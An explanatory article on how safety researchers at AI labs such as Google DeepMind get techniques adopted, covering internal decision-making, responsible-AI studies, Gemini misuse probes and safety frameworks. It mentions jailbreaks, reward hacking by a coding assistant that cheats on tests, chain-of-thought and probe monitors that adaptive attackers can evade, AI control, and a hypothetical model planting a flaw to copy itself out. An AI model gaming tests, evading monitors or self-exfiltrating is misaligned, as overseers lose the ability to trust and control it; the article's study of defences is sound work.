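# How safety researchers get their work adopted inside AI companies

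## How a large AI company makes decisions about safety

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. They employ safety researchers, who study how such models could cause harm and look for ways to prevent it. Some harms are possible today, such as a model helping a criminal break into a computer system, and others could come later with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

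A safety researcher at a lab can show that a method works and publish a paper about it, and the company may still not use it. The paper usually describes experiments on a research model, but customers use a production model that other teams train, test, run and sell. The researcher has no authority over those teams. Whether the method reaches customers depends on how they use their engineering time and computing power, and on when they want to launch.

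Two people at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's general-purpose Gemini models, have described this process at length. Neel Nanda leads its team for mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a model does from the computations inside it. His manager, Rohin Shah, heads the AGI safety team, which works on risks from future, highly capable AI. Both gave interviews to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that offers career advice. Nanda's was in 2025, and the host, Robert Wiblin, dates the recording of Shah's to 4 December 2025. Shah stressed that his opinions were his own and not Google's.

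### No single decision maker

Nanda said he was describing large organisations in general, not DeepMind specifically. A start-up can act roughly like one mind with one objective, because everyone can know everyone else and follow what is going on. He argued that an organisation of more than about a thousand people cannot be run that way, so senior people delegate decisions. Stakeholders, the people or teams who must agree to a change or can slow it down, each protect one thing that matters to the organisation. People lower in the hierarchy settle small questions and pass important or disputed ones up to busier and more senior people, until they reach someone who can settle them.

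Suppose a safety researcher wants to add a check to the code that runs Gemini for customers. Many other people rely on that code, and each has to find out whether the check breaks something of theirs. Some will resist merely because it might. The proposal can stall even if none of them has a view about AI risk. If they cannot agree, the question goes to a manager who has little time for it and probably knows the method less well than they do.

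Wiblin asked whether this meant that one part of a company could push against another until somebody senior noticed. Nanda replied that this can happen, but he had been more struck that companies are "not efficient markets internally".

In an efficient financial market, prices already reflect what traders know, so an ordinary investor cannot expect to find a bargain. Nanda mostly stays out of the stock market for this reason. He used to think about companies in much the same way. If a project would make the company money, somebody was probably already doing it, and if it would not, probably nobody would allow it. He therefore did not know how much impact a safety team could have, since its work would probably either happen without it or be blocked.

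Nanda now thinks the belief was badly wrong. Even financial markets leave gaps, and hedge funds sometimes profit because their experts see what others miss. An AGI safety team has similar expertise in its own subject. His stronger reason is that markets contain many people whose whole job is to find inefficiencies, which they remove by trading. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that companies generally have nobody whose job is to look across the whole organisation for missed improvements, least of all in safety. People are busy with their own jobs. Machine learning engineers also tend to fix the problems they can see today and distrust predictions about future ones. Nanda finds this reasonable in many contexts, but it works less well for safety, where a problem can be subtle and a good remedy can take a long time to develop. So a good deal of work that nobody minds, and that some would welcome, will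 happen late or never if the safety team does not do it.

The analogy with markets is also weak in a way that supports Nanda's case. A trader who spots a mispriced share keeps the profit, but an engineer who spots a missing safeguard mostly gets extra work, while the benefit goes to users or the company. The engineer may therefore have little reason to act.

Wiblin objected that if a safety method makes the product better, commercial pressure should eventually lead companies to adopt it. Nanda answered that by then it is often too late to do it well. When a fault becomes urgent, people use the proven fix, usually further training on examples of the right behaviour, and this often works. He doubts that it would work on a model that deceives people, and a team in a hurry has no time to try less proven approaches. His argument seems plausible, but it is a forecast, and his own team exists to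 develop the alternatives.

### One model, a hundred constraints

Nanda's argument covers safety work that nobody picks up, but Shah described why even work that everybody wants can be delayed. A company like his has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model behaves) and run it on a single serving stack (the software and hardware that deliver its answers). The same model must follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly and speak several languages. Shah guessed that there are about a hundred such constraints, and they interact, so engineers who change the training process to make the model safer can find that it has become worse at something they had not thought to check. He gave the example of a dataset added in post-training, the later phase in which developers shape how a model behaves. Sometimes the new data damages an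 unrelated ability, and the team has to drop the data.

Every change therefore needs wide checking, which takes time, and the company can work on only a few of the many possible safety improvements at once. Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team largely knows what it needs to do. Over the past year or two, he said, it has come to need people who will do the obvious thing and get it into the product more than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. The team has therefore put more weight on software engineering.

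Wiblin suggested that such a fragile process must make it hard to respond quickly to a new danger. Shah partly agreed. The company's faster tools mostly don't change the model's weights. Engineers can adjust filters outside the model to target particular prompts or problems, but filters can't solve everything.

Nanda's and Shah's accounts are in slight tension. Nanda's implies that one more alert researcher can find and take up some of the available opportunities, while Shah's implies that a new safety proposal may only delay another one. Both can be true, because a lot of useful work doesn't change the model's weights. A researcher can build an evaluation or prepare a remedy for next year's problem without displacing anyone else's work. For changes to the model itself, though, Shah's account is more sobering, and researchers estimating their own influence there should subtract the value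 of whatever their proposal displaced.

### Apathetic or adversarial

Listeners asked whether Shah's team could veto a dangerous model. It cannot, because its role is advisory. Shah also disliked the question's assumption that safety staff and their company are opponents. He thought people who worry about AI would do better to model the company as apathetic.

He did not mean this quite literally. He pointed out that DeepMind has funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined, though nobody required it to. Later in the interview he preferred to say that companies are "well motivated but can only do a few things". Assuming apathy is his rule of thumb for dealing with such companies.

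The rule matters because someone who sees the company as an adversary will expect it to resist safety measures, whereas someone who sees it as apathetic will expect friendly inaction. If the company were an adversary, better evidence would achieve little, and it would make sense to seek a veto or apply pressure from outside. If it is apathetic, a proposal that leaves most of the work to others will stall even if they all like it, but a proposal has a fair chance if it spells out exactly what to do and shows that the company can still meet its other constraints. Shah advises outsiders to write the second kind of proposal.

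It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is indifferent to safety or hostile to it, because either kind of company would reject a proposal that demanded too much. Shah said that launch schedules matter a great deal at a company, and that safety staff can hold out for more time to test a model, but not for an unlimited amount. Both kinds of company would refuse a request beyond that limit. But if a lab turned down a ready-made safeguard that cost almost nothing and caused no delays, indifference would be a poor explanation. Shah did not give a count of such cases.

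### What ethics staff have told researchers

Nanda and Shah are both managers at the same company, and Nanda reports to Shah, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Social scientists have asked similar questions of staff responsible for AI ethics, or "responsible AI", who focus on issues such as fairness, privacy and transparency more than on AGI.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked in AI ethics. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms, the smallest of which had about 6,000 employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people for interviews, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study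 does not name the firms of those who agreed.

The interviewees had met little open hostility. Product teams were mostly agreeable, and one woman recalled that everybody said they were happy to help. But the interviewees lacked support from leadership, and with it the authority to require changes and the time and staff to carry them out. Product launches came first. Executives set the dates, product managers controlled the resources, and ethics advice often arrived after a team had trained its model, when acting on it would have meant delay. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that was holding up a launch.

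Ethics work was even harder to advance because companies judged their staff by metrics such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics had no comparable metric. An intern at a large technology company had to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restraining it. The evidence had to be so concrete that he did not think he saw any that qualified while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months. Such reorganisations were common, and each one could wipe out relationships that ethics staff had taken time to build.

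They needed those relationships because they relied mostly on persuasion. One interviewee would find out who had influence in a team before he presented any results to it. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Whether an issue was taken up for discussion depended a good deal on who they happened to be dealing with, and the people who raised issues bore the risk. The first interviewee had left an earlier employer because he expected to be the one who would have to warn people about a launch, without any protection if he did.

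Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are too few to prove much, but this is what one would expect if Nanda is right that nobody has the job of looking.

Colleagues who are friendly but do not act seem to fit Shah's description of an apathetic company, but the study also suggests a cause of the apathy. Executives chose launch dates and metrics that made it sensible for everyone below them not to act. The researchers call the result "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for adopting a policy in response to outside pressure while daily practice and results remain separate from it. Such a company may get the legitimacy it wants from an ethics team whether or not any product changes. Shah's choice between apathy and hostility omits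 this possibility, which reflects worse on the company than apathy does.

Later research also links leaders' commitment to responsible practice. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview and survey study of product managers working with generative AI, found that the odds of adopting each responsible practice were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high where leaders were committed as where no such organisational support existed. The survey cannot show that the commitment caused the adoption, though the managers' accounts in interviews were consistent with that. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who work in or closely with generative AI red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures before users do. They too report that organisational resistance and inertia weaken the work, so the pattern is not limited to Western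 firms. Their interviewees were young, however, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review, covering 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. It found that since about 2023, responsible AI work once left to lone advocates has increasingly moved to people with specialised roles and set procedures, and for some of them it now counts towards their performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies mention that companies often do not prioritise this work over other AI development, and papers from 2024 and 2025 still report this. Interviews were the main method, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so the count is better evidence of how staff see their position than of how often companies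 turn them down.

AGI safety researchers and ethics staff can have different advantages in getting their work adopted. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, co-leads post-training for Gemini and can take a recommendation against a launch to the level above her. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had no comparable route. Ethics staff can sometimes appeal to an existing law or to a customer who is asking for the safeguard. Deng and colleagues list both among the arguments practitioners use to persuade their leaders, along with the company's reputation, its long-term profit, and making the work itself take less effort. Researchers who prepare for harms that no model has yet caused will often have no such law or customer to cite.

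## Getting a safety technique into a production model

By the time of his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda's team had begun building interpretability tools for the Gemini models that customers use, an effort his colleague Arthur Conmy runs. Nanda said that the people who decide what goes into such a model care about whether a technique solves a problem that matters to them, what else it does to the model, what it costs to run, and how hard it is to add.

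### Four tests

A technique that works well can still fail on effectiveness if the company isn't worried about the problem it solves. Shah gave 80,000 Hours the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. A year or two earlier, researchers kept showing that models were easy to jailbreak, and took this as a sign that companies were bad at aligning them. DeepMind thought its models were not yet capable enough for such misuse to be a serious worry. "We hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks," Shah said. By December 2025 the models were more capable and the company was trying to stop jailbreaks, so it had a use for defences it would probably have ignored before.

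For side effects, Nanda's example is a monitor that reads a prompt, decides that the user is planning a cybercrime and stops the model from answering. It is very important that such a monitor rarely fires on normal traffic, and he said that papers often don't check this. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching every harmful request would add only ten true alarms, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones. The false alarm rate is therefore the number the product team most needs, and a researcher who reports only the 90% leaves it out.

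Running costs vary widely. Adding some examples to the training data is almost free, while having a second large language model read every query is very expensive. In his other 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda pointed out that a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini doubles Google's budget for running it. Delay also matters to Shah, who thinks a safeguard probably has no chance of being adopted if it does a lot of extra work between the model finishing its response and the user seeing it.

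Nanda thinks people often forget how much work implementation takes, and he gives the example of an imaginary model called Golden Rule Gemini. The name plays on Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's Claude in which researchers turned up the model's internal concept of the Golden Gate Bridge until it kept bringing up the bridge. For Golden Rule Gemini, they would find the concept "be ethical" and turn that up instead. This would add very little arithmetic to what the model already does. But engineers have optimised the code that runs Gemini for a particular sequence of matrix multiplications, and someone would have to change that code to do something different in the middle of the sequence. This is much easier on an open model whose speed nobody cares about.

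The number of teams that must agree depends on where the technique goes. A separate classifier that only reads the model's text needs the fewest because it doesn't change the model. Golden Rule Gemini needs agreement from the engineers who serve the model and the other teams that rely on their code. A new architecture, meaning a change to the basic design of the network, needs agreement from all of them plus the people who run pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. Nanda summarized that list as "basically everyone". Shah similarly says that safeguards that both read the model's internals and connect to the software around it involve many teams, so a monitor that only runs and alerts somebody is far easier to install.

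### Finding a use that others want

Nanda's way around this resistance is to find something that other people want today and that will also be useful for AGI safety later. A good example is preventing reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended, making it a worse product. One remedy is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A product team may want this monitoring to stop its coding assistant from cheating on tests, while a safety team may want it because it could later help detect signs that a model is deceiving people.

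The two teams can then push for the monitor together, even if one of them has no interest in AGI. Once it is running, engineers learn how to make it cheaper, and the company has a precedent and the infrastructure. The safety team then only has to ask for one addition to an existing system. Nanda also advises handing over finished code. A busy team can accept a pull request, a completed change ready to review and merge, much more easily than it can find engineers to build something on a researcher's promise that it is a good idea.

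A weakness of this plan is that the product team has what it wanted once the monitor catches cheating, and has no reason of its own to support the version that looks for deception. The safety team still has to win support for that version, though it will be asking for less.

### Safety work that improves the product

Nanda thinks safety work that doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work. People in the safety community often criticise a project for being capabilities work, meaning work that aims to make models more able. Nanda thinks this criticism makes little sense, because safety research is supposed to produce models that do what people want, and such models are commercially useful. He questions the point of a technique that has no path to making any system behave better. He makes an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way.

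Nanda counts anything that makes a model more useful as an advance in capabilities, so the claim is less radical than it sounds. A model that invents fewer facts is a more useful product, for example, but not necessarily better at designing a weapon.

Wiblin's objection that companies will do commercially useful work anyway applies here too, and Nanda again answers that a company in a hurry has too little time to prepare to do it well. A safety team that starts early can turn chain-of-thought monitoring, or tests that use interpretability, into options that others already consider realistic. This is a good reply when the remedy takes a long time to develop. But if customers are already complaining and more training data would fix the fault, a safety researcher who works on it may mostly be saving a product engineer some time.

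Another objection is that useful safety work speeds up the race to build more powerful models. Nanda replies that researchers should ask whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general, and that a project which advanced both a lot might be excellent. This test helps researchers choose between projects, but someone who thinks the world mainly needs more time could reject the project Nanda calls excellent. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability if its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A better monitor therefore makes a given model safer to release, but it may also directly bring the release forward, and preparation time does not address that concern.

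### Probes in Gemini

One safety technique has gone from research to a production model in public view. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Shah and Nanda are among its seven authors.

Training a model to refuse such requests is not reliable enough, so companies add monitors. A second language model can check each request, but one as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Gemini computes those numbers anyway, so the only extra cost is running the probe. Probes are hard to apply to cybersecurity because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, or even like ordinary programming.

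The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A basic probe averages the scores it gives each token, so a short harmful request in a huge amount of harmless code barely changes the average. Using the highest score instead catches the request, but a very long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score by accident. One probe of this kind wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

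As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

| Classifier | Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | Long harmless requests wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
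|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last column covers these and several other test sets. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. The researchers gave false alarms on legitimate security questions a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. By this measure, the selected probe came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 26% of attacks that develop over a conversation, compared with Flash's 14%, and 42% of a set designed to be hard to detect, compared with 21%.

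A false alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a product, since it would mean about 7,000 false alarms in the million requests imagined earlier. The researchers therefore also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies the clear cases at either end of its scale and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests brought the error below that of either monitor alone, and one combination beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and many overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

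Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in the versions of Gemini that customers use. They credit a separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, with adding the probes to those versions. They thank fifteen people in that group by name, more than twice the number of authors, which gives some idea of how much work implementation takes. The paper is good evidence that Google adopted the technique, but it doesn't show how many attacks the probes have stopped, because its error rates come from test sets rather than live traffic. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

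The case fits Nanda's account well, except that a probe is harder to install than a classifier that only reads text, because it has to read numbers from inside the running model. The lower running costs seem to have justified the extra work. Nanda hopes that probes will also detect deception or sabotage by the model itself, and a company that already runs probes for misuse would have less to build.

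### Preparing before anyone asks

A safety team is much freer to choose its research than to change Gemini. Nanda said that if a team expects a problem to become urgent in six or twelve months, it can start working on a solution now. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Shah as saying that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead.

It helps if the rest of the company can see the problem coming too. Safety frameworks are published policies in which companies name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards those levels require. Nanda likes them because he sees them as creating "managed crises". His example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set off DeepMind's early warning for the ability to help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the dangerous level, but the company had said it would have safeguards in place by the time one did. As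 a result, Nanda said, there was now a lot of energy and interest in building them. The misuse probes address the same risk, so the warning may well have helped their adoption, though the timing alone is not proof.

Shah is sceptical of a related idea, that the public should press companies for firm safety commitments. One of his reasons is that researchers change their minds. Two or three years earlier, many of them wanted to add alignment research to models' training data so that the models would become good at it. Many now want to filter it out, because it could teach a model to play a malicious AI or tell it how its developers plan to catch it. A binding promise would have locked in the older view. Shah's other reason is that a company that wants to get out of a commitment will change the policy. He pointed out that Anthropic had softened the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy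 since the first version in 2023.

Less than three months after Shah's interview, Anthropic gave him a stronger example. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, saying it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. GovAI, an AI governance institute, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Some of the stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry. One executive reasoned that it made no sense to bind one company while competitors raced ahead, Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely regard the change as a broken commitment.

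The new version also added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to Anthropic's log, a later revision in April allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside review of the risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

DeepMind also changed its framework in 2026, mostly to act earlier. Version 3.1, from 17 April, added "tracked capability levels", which trigger a proportionate assessment while a risk is significant but not yet severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, which could help a misaligned model avoid detection. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, as Frontier Risk notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But the wording gives the company a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind says it may change its approach over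 time and may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level in question. When a model sets off an alert, the company may even respond by moving the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant. Shah prefers such cautious language because he thinks Google is more likely to do what it says, though he is talking about his own employer.

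Nanda and Shah can both be right. A framework that the company is free to rewrite can still get people working on a safeguard a year early, which is all a managed crisis requires. The framework will be least dependable when the safeguard isn't ready and waiting would be expensive, because the company then has the most reason to change the rule. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise to pause. That is only one case, but it suggests that a safeguard already in use may last longer than a promise, which supports Nanda's habit of getting safeguards installed.

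For people who do not trust a company's staff to use this freedom well, Shah recommends outside auditors with real access and enough time to learn the details. Failing that, he likes scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on how they handle severe risks and can change its criteria as the research changes.

### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers cannot submit code changes to DeepMind. Nanda said that he and his colleagues are much better placed than any outsider to persuade the Gemini team, because they can work directly with the models and know which evaluations the team cares about, some of which are not public. Outsiders therefore need to convince the company's safety team first, with research strong enough that the team will spend its own time filling in the missing evidence.

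Shah and Nanda both advise outsiders to contact companies early, and not to start with the most senior people. Shah said that asking somebody at a company whether a project would be useful is probably the best way to improve its chances, and that surprisingly many people don't do it, but he gets too many emails himself to say much in reply. Nanda suggests writing to somebody who joined his team in the past year, who is more likely to have time and can pass a promising idea to more senior colleagues. He praises Redwood Research and METR, two independent AI safety organisations, for talking to people at the companies throughout a project.

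Shah set out what makes research usable in a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen". He advised researchers to ask whether the company cares about the problem. If it does, they should offer either a solution or a way of measuring the problem, since a busy team is unlikely to use work that only improves its understanding. Someone with a solution should estimate whether it works and how much compute, delay and complexity it would add. Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are fairly easy to adopt. Shah would find a dataset compelling if it improved a measure he cared about without harming three others that it might plausibly have damaged.

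His last piece of advice is to use the simplest method that works. Academic incentives favour novelty, and researchers keen on a new method often put too little effort into the ordinary one they compare it with. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, an elaborate tool for breaking a model's activations down into concepts. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that these were good for suggesting unexpected explanations but worked less well than simple probes when the team already knew what it wanted to detect. The Gemini researchers did have a good reason to use a more complicated probe, because the simplest one failed badly on long prompts.

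When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. He especially valued its distinction between models that developers trust to act as monitors and models that they don't. This is more conceptual than his advice would suggest, although Redwood's first paper also showed how to measure the safety and usefulness of different arrangements. Shah expects that in the medium term, AI control will be the main argument that Gemini will not cause harm through loss of control.

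A safety technique still needs someone to build it. At the time of the interview, DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to work on control, which fits with Shah wanting people who implement the obvious thing. Nanda was also looking for engineers, for a small group under Vikrant Varma that speeds up the AGI safety team's research. He said engineers who were fast and could navigate large, complicated software could have a big impact there without knowing much about machine learning. Shah still wants research skills too, because testing a safeguard properly means building a good evaluation and not tuning the safeguard merely to pass it.

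## Becoming an adviser whom decision makers trust, and what it costs

A safety team can't write code in advance for lab decisions such as whether to launch a model or how long to test it. Safety researchers can affect these decisions only through the people who make them. Wiblin asked Nanda whether someone inside a company could do that while commercial and geopolitical races push companies to decide quickly. Nanda thought they could have a lot of impact if the key decision makers trust them and listen.

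### Warnings that people believe

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that becoming a trusted adviser need not mean "playing politics". He described a neutral technical adviser who knows the subject very well and isn't ideological. This adviser works out who the key decision makers are and earns a reputation with them for being competent and thoughtful, until the decision makers start asking for advice. The adviser still has to understand the bureaucracy, and spends a lot of time not doing research. Nanda gave Shah as an example and said he is very influential at DeepMind, largely because he works this way, but did not name a decision that Shah had changed.

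The reputation depends on accurate warnings. Nanda thinks people in the safety community sometimes hype everything as dangerous because they believe nobody will listen otherwise. He wants DeepMind's safety team to say so when a claim is scaremongering, and to describe a somewhat concerning problem as somewhat concerning, so that people listen when a real danger appears. If one launch in twenty is dangerous, an adviser who objects to all twenty is right 5% of the time, and managers will learn to ignore the objections, as they would a monitor's frequent false alarms. An adviser who objects to three, including the dangerous one, is right a third of the time.

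Managers can only reward advisers for accuracy if they find out who was right. With catastrophic risks, they may not find out until it is too late, and in the meantime an adviser who rarely objects is more pleasant to deal with. An adviser's reputation for good judgement could therefore come partly from being agreeable, and the adviser might not be able to tell.

Nanda is also careful about his own forecasts, and refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is or when he expects AGI. He said people give too much weight to a prominent person's estimates, and that being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting. He also thinks his estimates would change little about what the community should do, which is to prepare for AGI arriving soon but be wary of anything that would destroy its credibility if AGI took more than five years.

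### Who deals with the rest of the company

Wiblin put to Nanda an objection from Beth Barnes, who runs METR and whom he had interviewed earlier in 2025. As he summarised it, many technical people join large AI companies hoping to influence management's decisions, but doing so is a specialised job that involves talking to everybody and building agreement. Machine learning researchers spend most of their time on research, and they may not be good at organisational politics anyway.

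Nanda saw some truth in this. People sometimes tell him that they care about safety and should therefore work at a frontier AI company. He thinks this is probably better than nothing, but that they could do much better with a plan, such as becoming very good at navigating the organisation or becoming widely respected experts. However, he told 80,000 Hours that the vast majority of people who have an impact on safety at DeepMind do neither. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others support them with research and engineering. They show that a technique works, make it cheaper, check its side effects or write the code. Nanda said that in some ways this work takes more time than navigating the organisation.

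This division of labour answers much of Barnes's objection, since most of the team doesn't need political skills. It also makes everybody's influence depend on a few people. If Shah and Dragan left, their colleagues would have equally good evidence but would lose their best route to decision makers. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same problem when reorganisations broke up their relationships.

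### Advice without a veto

Even senior safety staff can only make recommendations. Shah told 80,000 Hours that when he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to Dragan, who started out as DeepMind's head of safety. If she agrees, she takes it one level higher and recommends against the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule a recommendation.

So an objection can succeed only if Dragan agrees with it, and her superiors can still reject it. For safety, her post-training role has the advantage of giving her a lot of power over the model and the drawback of making her share responsibility for getting it finished. Shah did not give an example of a launch that this route had stopped. The company seems firmer about some present-day harms. Before any launch, for instance, it tests whether the model will help write suicide notes or incite violence, and Shah said it won't launch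 a model with sufficiently bad results.

Shah doesn't think his team should want a veto. He considers it unhealthy for safety staff to need hard power over their own company, and sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. A veto also has a practical drawback, because colleagues who fear it have a reason to consult the safety team late and tell it little. But the listeners who asked about a veto wanted to know what happens if an executive has the right information and launches anyway. Better advice cannot help in that case, and outside auditors, Shah's preferred check on companies, would need the power to stop the launch.

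### What changed researchers' minds

DeepMind used to survey its researchers about existential risk and other safety issues, including what had changed their minds over time. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he thought all but one respondent had named some improvement in capabilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. He was speaking from memory and did not say how many people answered or when. Respondents may also have forgotten the arguments that had prepared them to see GPT-4 as a warning. Still, the answers are discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade colleagues by argument alone. They suggest that an adviser will be most persuasive just after a new model has surprised people, and should have a proposal ready by then.

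Shah takes a similar view of a global pause in AI development. He thinks the main obstacle is that people don't agree that AI would take over the world, and that good scientific evidence, in either direction, would do most to settle the disagreement. Borrowing the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of "asymmetric weapons", he argues that a good experiment mostly helps the side that is right, while rhetoric can help either side. Shah thinks a takeover is unlikely, but he said he would change his mind a good deal if his company caught a model planting a security flaw so that it could later copy itself out of the company.

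Waiting for evidence could mean getting it too late. Shah thinks this is unlikely for capabilities, because progress has been fairly smooth and developers can leave a safety margin. But he accepts that a model's tendency to do harm could change a lot between versions, since it depends on details of post-training.

### A request to speak publicly

An adviser who wants to keep executives' trust has to be careful in public, and some people outside the labs think the trust isn't worth that restraint. In September 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and a co-author who writes as Ishual published an online appeal to safety-minded lab employees who think the race to AGI is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban. The two urged these employees to say so publicly, even if they kept their jobs.

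Bagiński and Ishual argued that countries and companies will not agree to stop unless each can see that others want to, so people who privately favour a ban make it less likely by keeping quiet. They did not think it hypocritical to call for a ban while working at a lab. They compared it to the Cold War, when the United States was willing to go on building warheads while making clear that it wanted a negotiated reduction. They also asked influential employees to press their labs to promise not to retaliate, and asked outsiders to be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who joined a lab and said nothing.

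Nanda replied below the post that he disagreed with the proposed ban. He did not think it was remotely achievable politically, expected governments to carry it out badly if they tried, and did not believe alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed. If he were to campaign for a policy, he would choose one with a better chance of success. He was therefore not hiding a preference for a ban, and he asked readers to consider that he might disagree with them before concluding that he was corrupt.

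His other argument would apply even to someone who wanted a ban. He thought a public statement would probably either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy colleagues because of the trouble it might cause the lab. Annoying them would make it harder for him to change things inside.

Nanda did publicly agree with a milder statement from an OpenAI researcher, who called it really bad to race to build superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe, and wished people could coordinate not to. Nanda pointed out that even someone who opposed any government ban could accept this statement.

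Nate Soares, who had just co-written a book arguing for a global ban, took up the argument about influence. He thought many policymakers were unsure whether the race and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better off without it. Nanda doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning of the dangers and the heads of the labs were not calling for a stop. He would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, spoke out. Even if half of all safety staff did, he thought, politicians would still see experts disagreeing.

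Soares answered that saying "there's lots of risk" is very different from asking the world to shut everyone down, including one's own employer. He said several elected officials had told him they noticed that nobody at the labs was asking for this. He thought even 12 respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues, and eventually their leaders, to express the view.

Nanda was more sympathetic to changing a lab's culture, but he would pursue it internally. He suggested circulating a memo, or posting the most convincing examples of worrying AI behaviour where many colleagues would see them. He expected this to be very hard but to get easier as AI became scarier, which fits Shah's survey. Soares agreed that for a researcher with little public profile, a brave attempt inside the company was probably better than a public statement. They still disagreed about people like Nanda,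 who already speak to large audiences.

### Permission to talk to the press

Soares thought that podcast listeners hear a lot of cheerful optimism from alignment researchers and conclude that the scientists have things under control. Nanda agreed that interviews were a real problem but thought it was hard to avoid. He guessed that large companies generally let employees speak to journalists or go on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines. He described this as a repeated game, in which an employee who says something explosive gets attention for one interview and then loses permission for the next. Communications departments also often require the right to edit a podcast, and its makers have reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later.

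Researchers can get around some of this with jargon. Nanda gave the example that "self exfiltration" makes a worse headline than "escape the data center". He said that in interviews that aren't purely technical, he says only true things, takes care with the more provocative ones, and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He advised people to assume that anyone addressing a large audience, especially on behalf of a large company, is not fully speaking their mind. He cited his own recent podcast interview as an example, and was sad that some viewers might draw wrong conclusions from it.

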